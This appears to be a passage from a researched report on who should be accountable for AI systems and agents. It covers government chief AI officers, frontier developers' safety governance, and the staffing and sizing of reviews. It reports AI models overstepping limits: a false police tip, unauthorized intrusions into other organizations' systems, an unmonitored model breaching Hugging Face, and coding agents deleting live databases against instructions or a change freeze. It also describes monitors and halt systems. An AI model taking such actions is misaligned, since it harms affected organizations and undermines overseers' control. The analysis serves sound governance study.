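The most useful finding is probably that companies recalled, suspended or removed the system in more than half of the incidents, usually after the harm had become public. Reporters have more reason to mention a shutdown than a committee, so missing information is less of a problem here. Someone at these companies evidently had the power to stop the system, but usually used it late. This raises the question of whether a named executive would have heard about the problem sooner.

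Researchers could use the same database to test this. For each incident, they would need to use company filings or a questionnaire, instead of news reports, to find out who was accountable for the system on the day it began to fail. They would then have to do the same for similar companies that had no incident. If 30% of the companies with incidents had a named executive, compared with 50% of the others, that would be some evidence that the executive helps.

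### Why the US government cannot settle the question

The US government looks like a promising place to test the effect of chief AI officers, because it requires agencies to have them. The White House budget office, OMB, introduced this requirement in March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10, which also required large agencies to have governance boards. Its replacement in April 2025, M-25-21, kept both requirements. The large agencies, such as the Department of Defense and the Social Security Administration, are the 24 listed in a 1990 law on financial management.

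Requiring both arrangements prevents a clean comparison between them. Every agency had to have an officer at the same time, so there is no group of similar agencies without one, and no agency had to set up a board instead. Under the 2024 memo, an agency's second-in-command chaired the board and the chief AI officer was vice-chair, so the same person had a leading role in both. If the Department of Veterans Affairs then had fewer incidents, nobody could tell whether the officer or the board caused the drop.

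Researchers could compare large agencies, which have both a chief AI officer and a board, with small ones that have only an officer. At best, this would show the effect of adding a board. But a small commission might use AI to sort its email while a large agency uses it to decide millions of benefit claims, so large agencies would probably have more incidents however well their boards worked.

The memos also required agencies to list their uses of AI and to test, assess and monitor the riskiest ones. M-25-21 gave them until April 2026 to apply these practices to "high-impact" AI or stop using it. A drop in incidents after that date could result from the tests, even if the officers only approved them.

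Federal use of AI was also growing fast, so researchers would have to adjust any count of incidents for the amount of use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that uses of generative AI at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

Researchers may learn more from waivers than from appointments. A chief AI officer can waive a required practice for a particular system after concluding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. The officer who has this power to let a system continue without a safeguard must also promote the agency's use of AI.

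The number of waivers is hard to interpret by itself. An agency with none might follow every practice, or it might avoid needing waivers by classifying few systems as high-impact. Auditors could tell which by choosing systems at random, including some the agency considers low-risk, and checking whether anyone had tested them. They could also ask how often the officer had refused a waiver. An officer who has granted twenty and refused none may have received only good requests, but probably hasn't restrained anyone much.

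OMB could have run a better experiment by staggering the requirements. It could have randomly assigned half the small agencies to appoint an officer in the first year and the other half to set up a committee, then required every agency to have both in the third year. The two groups would have been similar at the start, so a later difference in their incident rates would have been evidence about which arrangement was safer. But there would still have been far too few agencies to detect anything but a very large effect.

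### How large a real test would have to be

Serious incidents are rare, so a study needs a very large number of companies to detect even a worthwhile improvement. Suppose 2% of companies have a serious AI incident each year, and that a named executive cuts this to 1.5%. The number of firm-years needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates, 0.02 and 0.015. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The first term is 7.84, the second is about 0.0344 and the last is 0.000025, so n is about 10,800. Researchers could follow 2,160 companies with a named executive and 2,160 without for five years. They would expect 216 incidents in one group and 162 in the other.

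The table shows how the number changes with the incident rate and the size of the effect.

| Yearly rate without the executive | Yearly rate with the executive | Firm-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 8% | 6% | 2,550 |

Halving the rate would be much easier to detect than cutting it by a quarter. Counting less serious incidents would help too, as the last row shows. That row uses the 8% of organizations that reported an incident to McKinsey, although this may not be a yearly rate. But companies have more discretion over whether to notice and report minor incidents, so the data would be worse.

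These are minimum figures. A company that had no incident last year is probably less likely than average to have one this year, so five years of data from one company provide less information than one year from each of five companies. The calculation also assumes groups of equal size. If 76% of companies already have a chief AI officer, the study would need about 31,700 firm-years in total instead of 21,600. The 24 large federal agencies would take 450 years to produce the 10,800 years of data needed for one group.

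A larger sample does not correct a bias in reporting. Suppose the true rate of serious incidents is 2% at companies without a named executive and 1.5% at companies with one. If the first group detects and discloses half of its incidents and the second group two-thirds, both will have a reported rate of 1%. The executive would have prevented a quarter of the incidents, but a study of reported incidents would find no effect, however many companies it included.

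A study that starts with incidents, as Mumtaz and colleagues' did, would need fewer companies. If half of the companies without an incident had a named executive, researchers would need about 740 companies that had a serious incident and 740 that didn't to detect the same effect. The 480 incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues studied are too few, and some companies probably appear several times.

Detection time would be the easiest outcome to test, because researchers could plant the same harmless errors at every volunteer company. They would need only about 63 companies in each group to detect a moderate difference of half a standard deviation. Ideally, they would assign the arrangement at random. For example, some companies could give one executive the authority to stop a system, while others gave it to a committee, with both arrangements lasting six months. A few industry associations could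 probably recruit enough members for the trial.

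## How do AI developers assign responsibility for safety, and what do their incidents show?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all divide responsibility for safety between named people and committees, so none of them purely represents either arrangement. Anthropic comes closest to having a single accountable executive, and it still took months to discover some of its failures in 2026. These companies build many of the models that AI agents run on, and they publish much more about who decides what than a typical retailer.

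### Two approvals at Anthropic

In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic committed to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The officer is responsible for carrying out the policy, which covers catastrophic risks such as AI that helps people make biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, took on the role in 2024.

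Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with developing or releasing the models. They usually inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards, the latter being a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors.

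The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway. This exception is sensible because executives racing competitors will find that argument tempting.

Requiring two people to agree works like the veto in Sah and Stiglitz's model. If each independently misses 20% of dangerous releases and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones, together they approve 4% of the dangerous releases and block 19% of the safe ones. But a chief executive and a chief science officer who read the same report are unlikely to make independent mistakes. The policy also has no rule for disagreements between them, and it doesn't require the board's consent to remove the officer, which is the kind of protection James Lam wanted for the chief risk officer at E*Trade Bank.

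The officer does have several of the powers that the owner of a refund agent would need. The officer approves decisions to develop and deploy models, reviews major contracts, and checks whether the safety work has enough resources. Employees can report breaches of the policy to the officer, or to an executive who doesn't work for the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, it must go to at least one board member.

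Anthropic also hires an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The review doesn't cover whether the decisions turned out well.

### An advisory group at OpenAI

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so these roles may change.

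When California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, the company agreed that the board committee could halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds permitted it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, counts 20 concessions in the agreements and considers the most important to be the requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission when making safety and security decisions. A director therefore shouldn't approve a risky model to spare shareholders the cost of a delay, though outsiders would find it hard to prove that a director had done so.

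OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It assigns some duties to parts of the company rather than to people. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU rules, and OpenAI OpCo LLC for complying with California's. From these assignments, a regulator can tell which entity to fine but not which person should have read an alert. The head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel can propose changes to the framework, which is a much smaller power than stopping a release.

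### Councils at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind relies most on committees. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give substantial help with a cyberattack. When a model reaches a threshold, the company prepares a response plan for review and approval by governance bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. In a September 2025 update, Google DeepMind added reviews of the case for safety before some large-scale internal uses of models.

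These councils have named leaders. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council in 2025. But the chair of a council that approves a plan isn't necessarily accountable for the outcome, and the framework gives no individual a role like that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Internal experts | Safety Advisory Group | Teams that prepare the response plan |
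| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership | Governance councils |
| Who else can stop a release | Board and trust, in some cases | Board's Safety and Security Committee | – |
| Who checks | Board, trust and outside reviewers | Board committee and outside evaluators | AGI Safety Council and outside evaluators |

All three have allowed some outside checks. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the independent evaluator METR examined the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated.

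### What the European code asks for

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks developers of the most capable models to have both named executives and a committee. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks, which are dangers that could spread widely through society, such as large-scale cyberattacks or people losing control of an AI system. It divides responsibility for them into four parts:

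- A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company assesses and reduces the risks.
- Executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research, own those risks.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work. This person must not also run research or product development.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the process works, with outside help where appropriate.

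The code also asks companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Developers that follow it should avoid two of the problems that may have occurred at banks. The head of research is still responsible for the risks after the company appoints a risk officer, and so has less excuse to stop checking for them. The executive who monitors the risks is also not responsible for launching products.

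Many chief AI officers couldn't fill the monitoring role, because their main job is to speed up the use of AI. A chief science officer who runs research couldn't fill it either. The code would let Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also run research, but the company would then need another executive to do the monitoring.

A developer could still satisfy the code on paper by appointing a risk officer with no influence, as some banks may have done under Dodd-Frank.

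### How long Anthropic took to notice

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic informed the police on 7 October. The police hadn't known about the tip until then. They found it in the website's records, labelled as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to detectives.

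Anthropic told the police about the false tip 81 days after its model sent it, and most of that time passed before the company knew about the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, repeats a report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, the company took at most 19 days to tell the police once it knew, and faster detection would have shortened the delay far more than faster disclosure. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports that the police were angry about the whole delay.

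Anthropic described this kind of behaviour on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some cases involved websites of federal, state and local government agencies. The company notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It also stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

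The delay was longer in a more serious case. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff found transcripts the search had missed and discovered a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

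| Failure | Who noticed | Delay before anyone noticed | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False homicide tip | Anthropic | More than two months | Philadelphia police, then the public |
| Unauthorized access in January | Anthropic, while preparing material for METR | About seven months | Affected organizations, then the public |
| Gap in safeguards against weapons misuse | Anthropic | Up to eleven months | Readers of its August risk report |
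| Unsanctioned actions in a British government test | The UK AI Security Institute | – | The public, on 4 August |

The third row is the fairest test of the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer's policy concentrates on catastrophic risks, so a false tip that ends up in a spam folder is mostly outside it. But the policy does cover classifiers, programs that screen requests for help with dangerous activities such as making chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in these classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The company had a named officer responsible for the policy throughout, so having one doesn't guarantee early detection.

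The officer may still have helped. Without one, the gap might have lasted two years, or Anthropic might never have disclosed it. No similar developer without such an officer exists for comparison, and comparing Anthropic with OpenAI or Google DeepMind would not separate the officer's effect from differences in the companies' models, tests and willingness to publish.

Outsiders played a part in two of the four discoveries. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in the British test, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute ran the test, so it was well placed to notice. METR's part in the January case was less direct, because Anthropic found the missing transcripts before METR had given any opinion on them. A company that has to prepare its records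 for an outsider may find problems that its own staff otherwise had no reason to look for.

Since the summer's incidents, Anthropic has tried to shorten the delay by automating detection. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Someone still has to decide how to respond, but they should hear about the problem the same day.

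### Who can stop a model

During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

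A person or committee deciding which models to monitor would depend on the same estimate. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory when training its most capable models, so no one has to judge each one. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required. Whoever is responsible for safety therefore needs control over a large budget, or the support of someone who has it.

In August, the company also announced a pause of about two weeks in some training and put its largest training run on hold. It then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company described pausing as a competitive disadvantage.

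These pauses are better evidence of authority than an organization chart, because they show that people at OpenAI could stop some of the company's most valuable work. But both pauses followed incidents, so they don't show that the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee could have stopped a model that had so far behaved well. The company's leaders could have ordered the September pause without either body, and so could a single executive with the same authority.

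In November, OpenAI described a system for stopping models faster. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks models running across the company's research computers and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is also designed to stop the models if the system itself fails.

The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop the model. OpenAI's new monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If the alert takes the full 30 minutes and the person on duty decides in ten, the model runs for about 41 minutes. If that person must instead convene a committee that meets two hours later, it runs for more than two and a half hours. Giving the person on duty authority to stop the model would therefore save nearly two hours, far more than the 35 seconds saved by making the halt instant.

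For some problems, OpenAI doesn't wait for a person to decide. Its monitoring automatically stops a research job if it detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. An automatic stop makes sense when a false alarm loses only a few hours of research, but it would be harder to justify for a service that millions of people are using.

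People still make the slower decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, use by employees and public release, and the company requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should also have to document their safety measures before continuing to train frontier models. A review before employees start using a model is useful because Anthropic's incidents happened in tests and internal use, before or apart from any public release, and a committee that only approved launches would not have foreseen them.

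### Whether bad news travels

Anthropic's risk reports let outsiders check whether the people in charge hear and accept unwelcome conclusions. In February, the company concluded that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Anthropic had given METR unpublished material for the review and planned to revise the public version.

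In August, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR objected again in November, writing that the report had understated the acceleration. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

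Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this judgment on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows either basis. METR's criticism may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic made the announcement in a securities filing, and companies have strong legal reasons to be careful about what they tell investors.

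The published assessment omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The reason is plausible, but the removal means outsiders have to trust METR's judgement or Anthropic's.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if a risk report covers models above the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also request a review at any time and must approve the reviewers. Without the trust's powers, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could postpone a required review by concluding that the models hadn't reached the threshold.

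At least 200 Anthropic employees must also receive the full risk report, so hiding a bad result would require many people to stay silent. Until July, Anthropic promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed this requirement because some information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

The other test comes from OpenAI, which announced on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

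The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company has to be able to protect secrets, even from people who mean well, but an outside evaluator can't do its work if employees are afraid to talk to it. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that made it hard to give METR what it needed.

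Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may wait for a lawyer's permission before mentioning it to METR, and the executive in charge of safety may also hear about it later. OpenAI could look for this effect by comparing how many concerns employees raised before and after October. A drop might only mean there were fewer problems, so the company would also need to ask employees anonymously whether they had kept a concern to themselves.

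## What would a named executive need in order to answer for AI agents?

An executive who answers for AI agents needs an up-to-date list of them, control over what each one can reach, the power to stop any of them, and money for monitoring and repairs. The power to stop an agent may not prevent harm, because an agent can do its damage before anyone reacts. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's main database in nine seconds.

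### Why agents blur responsibility

A person who handles refunds might make fifty decisions a day, and their manager can read a good share of them. An agent can make thousands, and if it has the returns policy wrong, it repeats the mistake every time. It may also do work that used to be split among several departments. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, describes an agent that explains a company's parental leave policy, works out whether an employee is eligible, suggests a plan and files the request. If the employee gets the wrong leave, HR, IT, compliance or the manager who runs the leave process could be responsible.

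In ordinary software, the team that builds a component usually fixes its faults. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, argues that this doesn't work for agents, because one harmful action can involve the model, the person who wrote its instructions, the team that owns the tool it used, and the manager who approved it. An agent's behaviour can also change overnight when a supplier updates the model. Conventional alarms may miss the resulting harm because they go off when software fails, and an agent that deletes the wrong file has carried out its command successfully.

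Iyer recommends naming owners for the gaps between teams, such as the point where one team's agent passes its output to another team's software. The advice is sensible but untested. Iyer scored three imaginary kinds of team against a set of failure scenarios, and the main result depends on assuming that teams working with agents have no owner for those gaps, so it can't show that naming one would reduce failures.

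### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, blames the deletion on Cursor, which makes the coding agent, and Railway, which hosted the database. Railway gave its own account in a post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on most of what happened but disagree about whose fault it was.

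On Friday 24 April, the agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of PocketOS's system. When some login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway storage volume that held the live database. On Saturday morning, car rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

#### Who had set the permissions

The agent deleted the volume using an access token, which works like a password for software. It found the token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also gave full control of the company's Railway account.

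Crane writes that every Railway token has these powers, and that customers have asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered narrower tokens, including some limited to a single project, but concedes that its website made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Either way, PocketOS had left a token where an agent could read it, without knowing that the token could delete everything. An executive who kept a list of tokens and tested what each one could do might have found the problem first.

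#### Who could have stopped it

Nobody could have stopped the agent in nine seconds. Crane was at his computer when, he told Aquino, he started getting texts because systems were going down. Even OpenAI's new halt system can take up to 35 seconds after someone decides to use it.

The safeguards that might have worked had to be in place before the agent acted. Its instructions prohibited some destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the agent deleted the volume anyway. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but a deletion made by software took effect immediately and required no confirmation. PocketOS could have prevented the loss by keeping the token away from the agent, and Railway could have prevented it by applying the same 48-hour delay to deletions made by software.

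#### Who owned recovery

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April, he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps its own off-site copies, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by software.

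PocketOS had to answer to its customers for a recovery that only Railway could carry out. Other Railway customers can't count on the company to recover their data. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for help after another accidental deletion. A reply said the company could do nothing unless the customer had made or switched on backups.

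Suppliers also depend on other suppliers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes a $124 billion fund that would have lost all its data at Google Cloud if it hadn't kept a backup with another company. A later note in The Pragmatic Engineer says Google Cloud blocked Railway's account on 20 May 2026, which took Railway offline less than a month after the PocketOS deletion. An executive who answers for agents therefore needs a recent backup outside the main supplier's control, and needs to have tried restoring it.

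#### What naming someone would have changed

Everyone at PocketOS presumably knew the founder was accountable, because he ran the company. Naming him would not have changed what the token could do. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was in a similar position when a coding agent erased a live website and its database after a small setup mistake on a new laptop (Fortune, 2026). Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support and admitted he had "over-relied on the AI agent".

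In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The user had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent could still make them.

In each of these three cases, the agent had enough access to destroy live data. Before anything goes wrong, an executive can ask what is the worst thing each agent could do with its current access. The cases became news because they were dramatic, so we can't infer from them how often such incidents happen or whether a committee would have done better.

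### How much can a person check?

Suppose a company runs 500 agents that each take 200 actions a day, or 100,000 in total. If someone reviews one action in every thousand and spends five minutes on each, the 100 reviews take a little over eight hours. That fills one person's workday and leaves 99.9% of the actions unreviewed. Reviewing all of them would take more than 1,000 people, about two for each agent.

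If one action in 100,000 is harmful, the company causes one harm a day. The number it doesn't know about at any time settles at roughly:

undiscovered harms = harms per day × detection time in days

If a company's AI agents cause one harm a day and each harm takes 60 days to detect, about 60 harms are undetected at any time. Halving the number of harmful actions would reduce that to about 30, while detecting each harm within a day would reduce it to about one. Even with one-day detection, the agents would still cause 365 harms a year unless the company used what it found to fix the causes.

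Fast detection also lets a company reverse some of the damage. Railway's 48-hour delay helps only customers who notice a deletion within two days, so a company that takes 60 days to notice would nearly always be too late.

Random reviews are good at finding common faults but almost useless for finding rare ones. The table shows what the reviewer would find in 100 randomly chosen actions a day, assuming they recognize every harmful action they read.

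| Harmful actions among 100,000 a day | Chance of finding one on a given day | Average wait until the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | About 1,000 days |
| 100 | 10% | About 10 days |
| 1,000 | 63% | Between one and two days |

A reviewer who checks a sample of agents' actions will probably see a faulty returns rule within about a day if it affects 1,000 customers a day. The reviewer has almost no chance of picking the single action in which an agent deletes a database, and even then it would be too late to prevent the deletion.

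The executive needs software that picks out the actions most worth reviewing. Suppose it flags 100 a day because they are irreversible, unusually large or outside the agent's normal work, and that these include half of all harmful actions. The same reviewer would then see a harmful action every two days instead of once in nearly three years. If the software holds each flagged action until the reviewer has read it, the reviewer can also prevent the harm.

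Reviewing flagged actions would be tedious, because only one in 200 would be harmful. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.5% of the time. IMDA suggests checking for this kind of automatic approval by tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they overrule an agent. But a low overrule rate wouldn't show that a reviewer was careless, since even a perfect reviewer would overrule the agent only 0.5% of the time here. Planting a few harmful requests among the real ones would be a better test.

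### When managers treat an agent as an employee

Some companies now give agents a name, a job title and a place on the organization chart. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, managers at these companies review an "AI employee's" work less carefully and pass more of it to someone else. The finding comes from an experiment in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026).

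The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organization listed AI agents on its charts. About a week later, 857 of them returned for an experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budgets that contained deliberate errors. The researchers told each manager, at random, that the author was an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same in every case.

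Across all the managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes, but it did affect those whose organizations already listed agents on their charts. The table gives the estimates for that group.

| Outcome | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review when this could cost them money | 50% | 72% |
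| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of their corrections that were right. It fell by about 16% in relative terms, while requests for another review rose by 44%. Managers told that a human employee had written the documents showed neither change.

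The effect is plausible but uncertain. If the 23% share also applied to the 813 managers, only about 190 of them worked for organizations that listed agents on their charts, or roughly 60 for each label. The published standard errors imply that the label changed these managers' accuracy by between 1 and 16 points more than it changed other managers'. For requests for another review, the range is 8 to 42 points. The corresponding differences in responsibility are just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. Organizations also chose whether to list agents, so something else about them could explain why their managers reacted differently. However, Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern by company size, industry or use of AI.

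Requesting another review was not necessarily a mistake, because the experiment paid managers for doing so if they had found fewer than half the errors and penalized them for it if they had found most. Managers who reviewed the AI employee's work missed more errors than managers who thought they were using a tool, so they had more reason to ask for help, and their requests matched their own performance better. But in a real company, the second reviewer may also assume that someone else will check the work.

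Managers missed many of the errors under every label, which may be the more worrying result. Those who thought an AI tool had written the documents found only 41% of the errors on average. A company that relies on a manager's signature to make an agent safe should expect the manager to miss many mistakes, at least when short of time.

Wiles and colleagues recommend giving each agent a human owner. Wiles told HRD that if an agent does something wrong, its owner should be "the one who's held responsible for it". The experiment supports the concern behind this advice, but it didn't test whether naming an owner makes managers more careful.

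Three of the four researchers work at an institute run by BCG, a consultancy. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarizes the result as managers finding 18% fewer errors, without mentioning that it applied only to a minority. BCG earns money by advising companies on AI, as do other consultants who call for an AI risk officer. They may be right, but they could profit from helping clients create the post, so they should have to support their claim with evidence about incidents.

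### Dividing the work

Named owners, an executive and a committee can each do something that the others do badly, so their duties are probably best divided as shown below. The last column shows whether each part rests on evidence about AI, an analogy with another field, or reasoning.

| Who | Main duties | Support |
|---|---|---|
| An owner for each agent | Sets its task, tests it, reads the complaints and answers for its results | Analogy: diversity programmes did better when someone was responsible. Reasoning: the owner knows the work |
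| One executive for all agents | Keeps the list, limits access, can stop any agent, and pays for logs and backups | Analogy: airlines' accountable executives and banks' senior risk officers. Reasoning: an emergency needs one person to call |
| A committee | Challenges high-risk launches and requests for wider access | Analogy: banks' voluntary risk committees with expert members. Reasoning: independent reviewers catch one another's mistakes |
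| An independent checker | Plants errors, tests the stop and the backups, and reports to the board | Evidence: one case in which preparing for an outside review led an AI developer to an incident. Analogy: security chiefs' work with internal auditors |

No study has shown that any of these four parts reduces AI incidents, and the evidence from other fields is mixed. The diversity study supports assigning the work clearly but doesn't favour any particular arrangement, and banks gained little from compulsory committees.

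The owner should usually be the manager whose department uses the agent, such as the head of customer service for the refund agent. If the executive took over this role, the manager might stop checking, as may have happened at banks. For an agent that works across departments, the company should choose one owner and write down which decisions the other managers control.

Owners can approve ordinary launches themselves. The committee should see an agent before the agent can do something serious or irreversible, such as deleting records, making large payments or changing a patient's prescription. Stopping an agent shouldn't require the committee's agreement.

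The executive's power to stop agents has to work at any hour, so staff on duty need permission to use it. Stopping an agent should also be easier than restarting it. Suppose an alarm indicates that the refund agent is wrongly refusing 20% of claims, and the alarm has an even chance of being false. The agent handles 200 claims an hour, and an investigation takes three hours. Stopping the agent delays 600 claims. Leaving it running causes 120 wrongful refusals if the alarm is real, or 60 on average. Stopping is better if a wrongful refusal is more than ten times as bad as a three-hour delay, as it probably is.

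Stopping an agent must also cut off its access. Switching off the model may leave behind a scheduled payment or a valid access token, and another agent could use the token. The executive also needs a plan for half-finished work. If the refund agent has approved 80 refunds and paid 50, someone has to find the other 30.

### What Singapore and Microsoft recommend

IMDA gives the most detailed advice, but it divides duties among senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users rather than asking for a single executive. The leaders, who could be anyone from the board to department heads, decide what agents may be used for and how staff should escalate problems. A company could follow this advice and still have nobody who can say how many agents it runs.

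The framework is stronger on preventing harm. It recommends requiring human approval for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, and blocking them by default if the approver can't be reached. For high-risk actions, it recommends limits built into the system over instructions the agent is supposed to follow. PocketOS had instructions but no such limit. The framework also advises companies to ask suppliers for access keys with narrow permissions and good logs, and to give an agent less to do if the supplier can't provide them.

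One of its case studies is similar to the PocketOS deletion. Tencent's coding agent can read files freely but needs approval to run a command. A user can approve a type of command permanently, but the system asks again if a later command of the same type looks riskier. The request that deleted PocketOS's database used an ordinary command for sending data over the internet, which a developer might well have approved in advance for harmless tasks. A second approval prompt could have prevented the deletion if Crane had read it.

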